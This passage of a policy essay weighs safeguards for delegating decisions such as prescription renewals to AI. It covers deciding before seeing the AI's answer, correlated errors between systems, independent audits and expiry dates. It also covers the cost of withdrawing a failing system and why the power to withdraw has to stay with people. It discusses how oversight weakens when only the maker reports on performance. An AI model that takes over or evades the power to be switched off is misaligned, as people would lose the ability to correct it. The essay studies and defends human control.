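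Deciding before seeing the software's answer takes about as long as doing the job without the software, so most of the time saved is lost. Busy reviewers will be tempted to write down a guess and wait for the software's answer. Deciding first also doesn't settle what to do when the two disagree. If the software is right in most disagreements, the doctor should switch to its answer nearly every time, so her own decision will rarely affect the outcome. Deciding first does keep her in practice, though, and it gives the clinic a running record of how good her judgment is.

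Another safeguard is for people to choose the goals and let the AI find the means. A state can't work out from better predictions alone how many extra strokes it should accept to spare a million patients a trip to the clinic. It could choose that trade-off itself and have the AI apply it.

But goals need constant revision, and someone has to notice when they are out of date. Sahoo expects governments to lock their current values into their AI systems, leaving out concerns that people recognise only later, and then to lose the habit of deliberation that would have revealed the omission. He supports this with argument rather than data. Evidence from users points to a more immediate problem, because people already ask AI advisers about goals. Claude's users asked it who was in the wrong, and a short conversation with an AI shifted people's views on public policy. Officials who want to set the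 goals themselves would have to do so before consulting the system that will carry them out.

### Second opinions and audits

A clinic can also compare one system's answers with another's. Suppose two systems each get 1% of yes-or-no renewals wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 2% of cases, which a doctor can review, and both are wrong on 1 in 10,000. With a million renewals a year, 100 mistakes go unnoticed. If each system shares half its mistakes with the other, 5,000 do. Systems that learned from similar data, or that run on the same underlying model, could easily overlap that much.

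Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use AI, the few companies that build it may gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Two advisers from the same company are also less of an independent check on each other. And if volume persuades better than accuracy, a person listening to rival advisers may side with whichever makes more claims. Limiting both to the same short length should help, judging by the experiment that took away the AI's advantage, though short answers may leave out information the person needs.

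Auditors review cases whether or not anybody complains, which matters because few people do. Insurers in the United States issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress, in a letter to Cigna, cited a group of prior authorization denials, about 80% of which the insurer eventually reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so unchallenged denials may be wrong less often, but only an audit would show whether they are.

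The auditor should have no stake in the answer. In December 2021 the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a tool to help gather and summarise medical evidence for disability claims. In April 2026 a senior official told Congress that errors were falling. The department's own appeals data show more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in 2026, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and it could be right, because the count would also rise if more veterans filed claims or appealed. But reviewers have also been sending back a growing share of decisions, and an agency that has promised Congress faster claims is badly placed to investigate why.

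Audits also become harder to interpret as the machine improves. Suppose the doctors in the earlier hypothetical get 10 renewals in 1,000 wrong and a system gets 4 wrong. If the doctors recheck 10,000 of the system's decisions, the two will disagree on about 140, and the system will be right in about 100 of those. A regulator who counted every disagreement as a machine error would put the system's error rate at 1.4% instead of 0.4%. One who got used to dismissing disagreements would miss the system's 40 real mistakes. To tell which side was right, the regulator would have to send the disputed cases to doctors with more time and better tests, or wait to see which patients came to harm.

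### Taking a decision back

If an audit finds a serious problem, somebody has to end the delegation, unless it expires by itself, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic does. But lawmakers can extend or remove expiry dates, as Congress did with American surveillance law. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave investigators new powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then, in 2006, made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, when Congress couldn't agree on renewing them.

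An expiry date is also little use once nobody else can do the work, and returning the work to people can become too expensive well before that. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the adviser acts without asking permission, and the person in charge can step in afterwards, but at a price. She steps in only if staying out would cost her more. Suppose a failing system would do $50 million of harm before its maker could fix it. If returning the work to doctors costs $30 million, the state will do it. If the doctors have since left and it now costs $80 million, the state will put up with the failing system, although the law hasn't changed.

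A power that people rarely use can still have an effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of impeachment. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 because he expected to lose an impeachment trial. The maker of a prescription system might take more care if it believed that the state could do without the system. It won't believe that if everyone knows the state would lose too much by doing so.

Withdrawing from AI does less harm if people practise it by regularly doing the work themselves, as in the AI-free intervals that some propose on the model of the Sabbath. *Who's in Charge?* uses celestial navigation as an example of a skill that people can lose to GPS without losing any power. But losing a skill matters more when somebody else can take away its replacement. That risk seems to have concerned the US Naval Academy, which began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015, nearly two decades after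 dropping it, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS.

Practice can fail too. Managers will schedule the drills for quiet weeks, and although a drill shows whether people can do the work, it doesn't show whether anybody would dare to order a real withdrawal.

### A rule that combines the two

These safeguards all take up skilled people's time. With 1,000 hours of doctors' time a year, a state could spend 3.6 seconds on each of a million renewals or half an hour on each of 2,000. The first option puts a doctor's name on every decision, but the second gives the state a good idea of whether the system works.

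This suggests a two-part rule. Whoever performs better handles a class of decisions, as long as the decisions are reversible and people could take the whole class back. People permanently keep the power to take it back, however good machines become at judging when to use that power. Doctronic's system could keep renewing prescriptions as long as it outperformed doctors, but people would decide whether it should continue. The rule leaves irreversible decisions, such as killing, to separate limits. It also treats a handover as irreversible if the people who could do the work would be gone within a few years.

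A rule that delegates decisions once AI performs better would also let an AI decide when to switch a system off, if it would judge that better than a medical board. People can correct any other mistaken delegation by withdrawing it, but they cannot correct this one, because they have given up the power to withdraw. A cautious planner would therefore accept some loss to postpone this step.

Under the exception, the board will sometimes withdraw a system that was working well. Suppose it does so once a decade, for six months, in the state where requiring doctors to decide every renewal causes 6,000 extra errors a year. That would add 3,000 errors a decade. Having doctors alone decide the random 5% of renewals proposed earlier would add about 3,000 more. The total is about a tenth of the 60,000 extra errors a decade that a full fixed limit would cause.

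The formal power to withdraw the system isn't enough, because the model of real authority applies to that decision too. If the board learns how the system is doing only from its maker, *E* is close to zero on the one question the board has kept, and the maker decides in practice when to withdraw it. The board needs its own audits, advisers with no tie to the maker, and doctors who still decide some cases unaided. But people are much more likely to stay well informed about one question than about a million renewals.

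### Whether competition undoes it

Competition matters most when somebody tries to use the power to withdraw an AI system. Suppose a clinic chain discovers that its system is failing and will cost it $2 million in legal claims. Going back to doctors would cost $1 million, so the chain would save money by withdrawing the system. But if its rivals keep the same system, the chain also loses $3 million of business while its own service is slower. Withdrawal then costs $4 million, so the chain keeps the system. If a regulator withdraws the system from every clinic at once, no chain loses business to a rival, and each pays $1 million to avoid $2 million in claims. The power to withdraw therefore has to belong to a body with authority over all the serious competitors.

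The same goes for the cost of staying ready. If machines improved until delegation was worth ten times as much, clinics that voluntarily kept 5% of renewals for doctors would fall to half the market in about nine years, instead of the 88 calculated earlier. A state would therefore have to require the 5% or pay for it, though this would demand much less of clinics than a full ban.

States can do this for clinics, lenders and employers within their borders, but no such body covers rival armies. A country that found a fault in its autonomous drones during a war would face the same problem as the clinic chain, with far more to lose by withdrawing alone. The rule gives little protection in war unless both sides keep people who can take over. Each side could at least count the other's trained pilots, which is easier than inspecting its software, but the count wouldn't show whether those pilots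 were choosing the targets.
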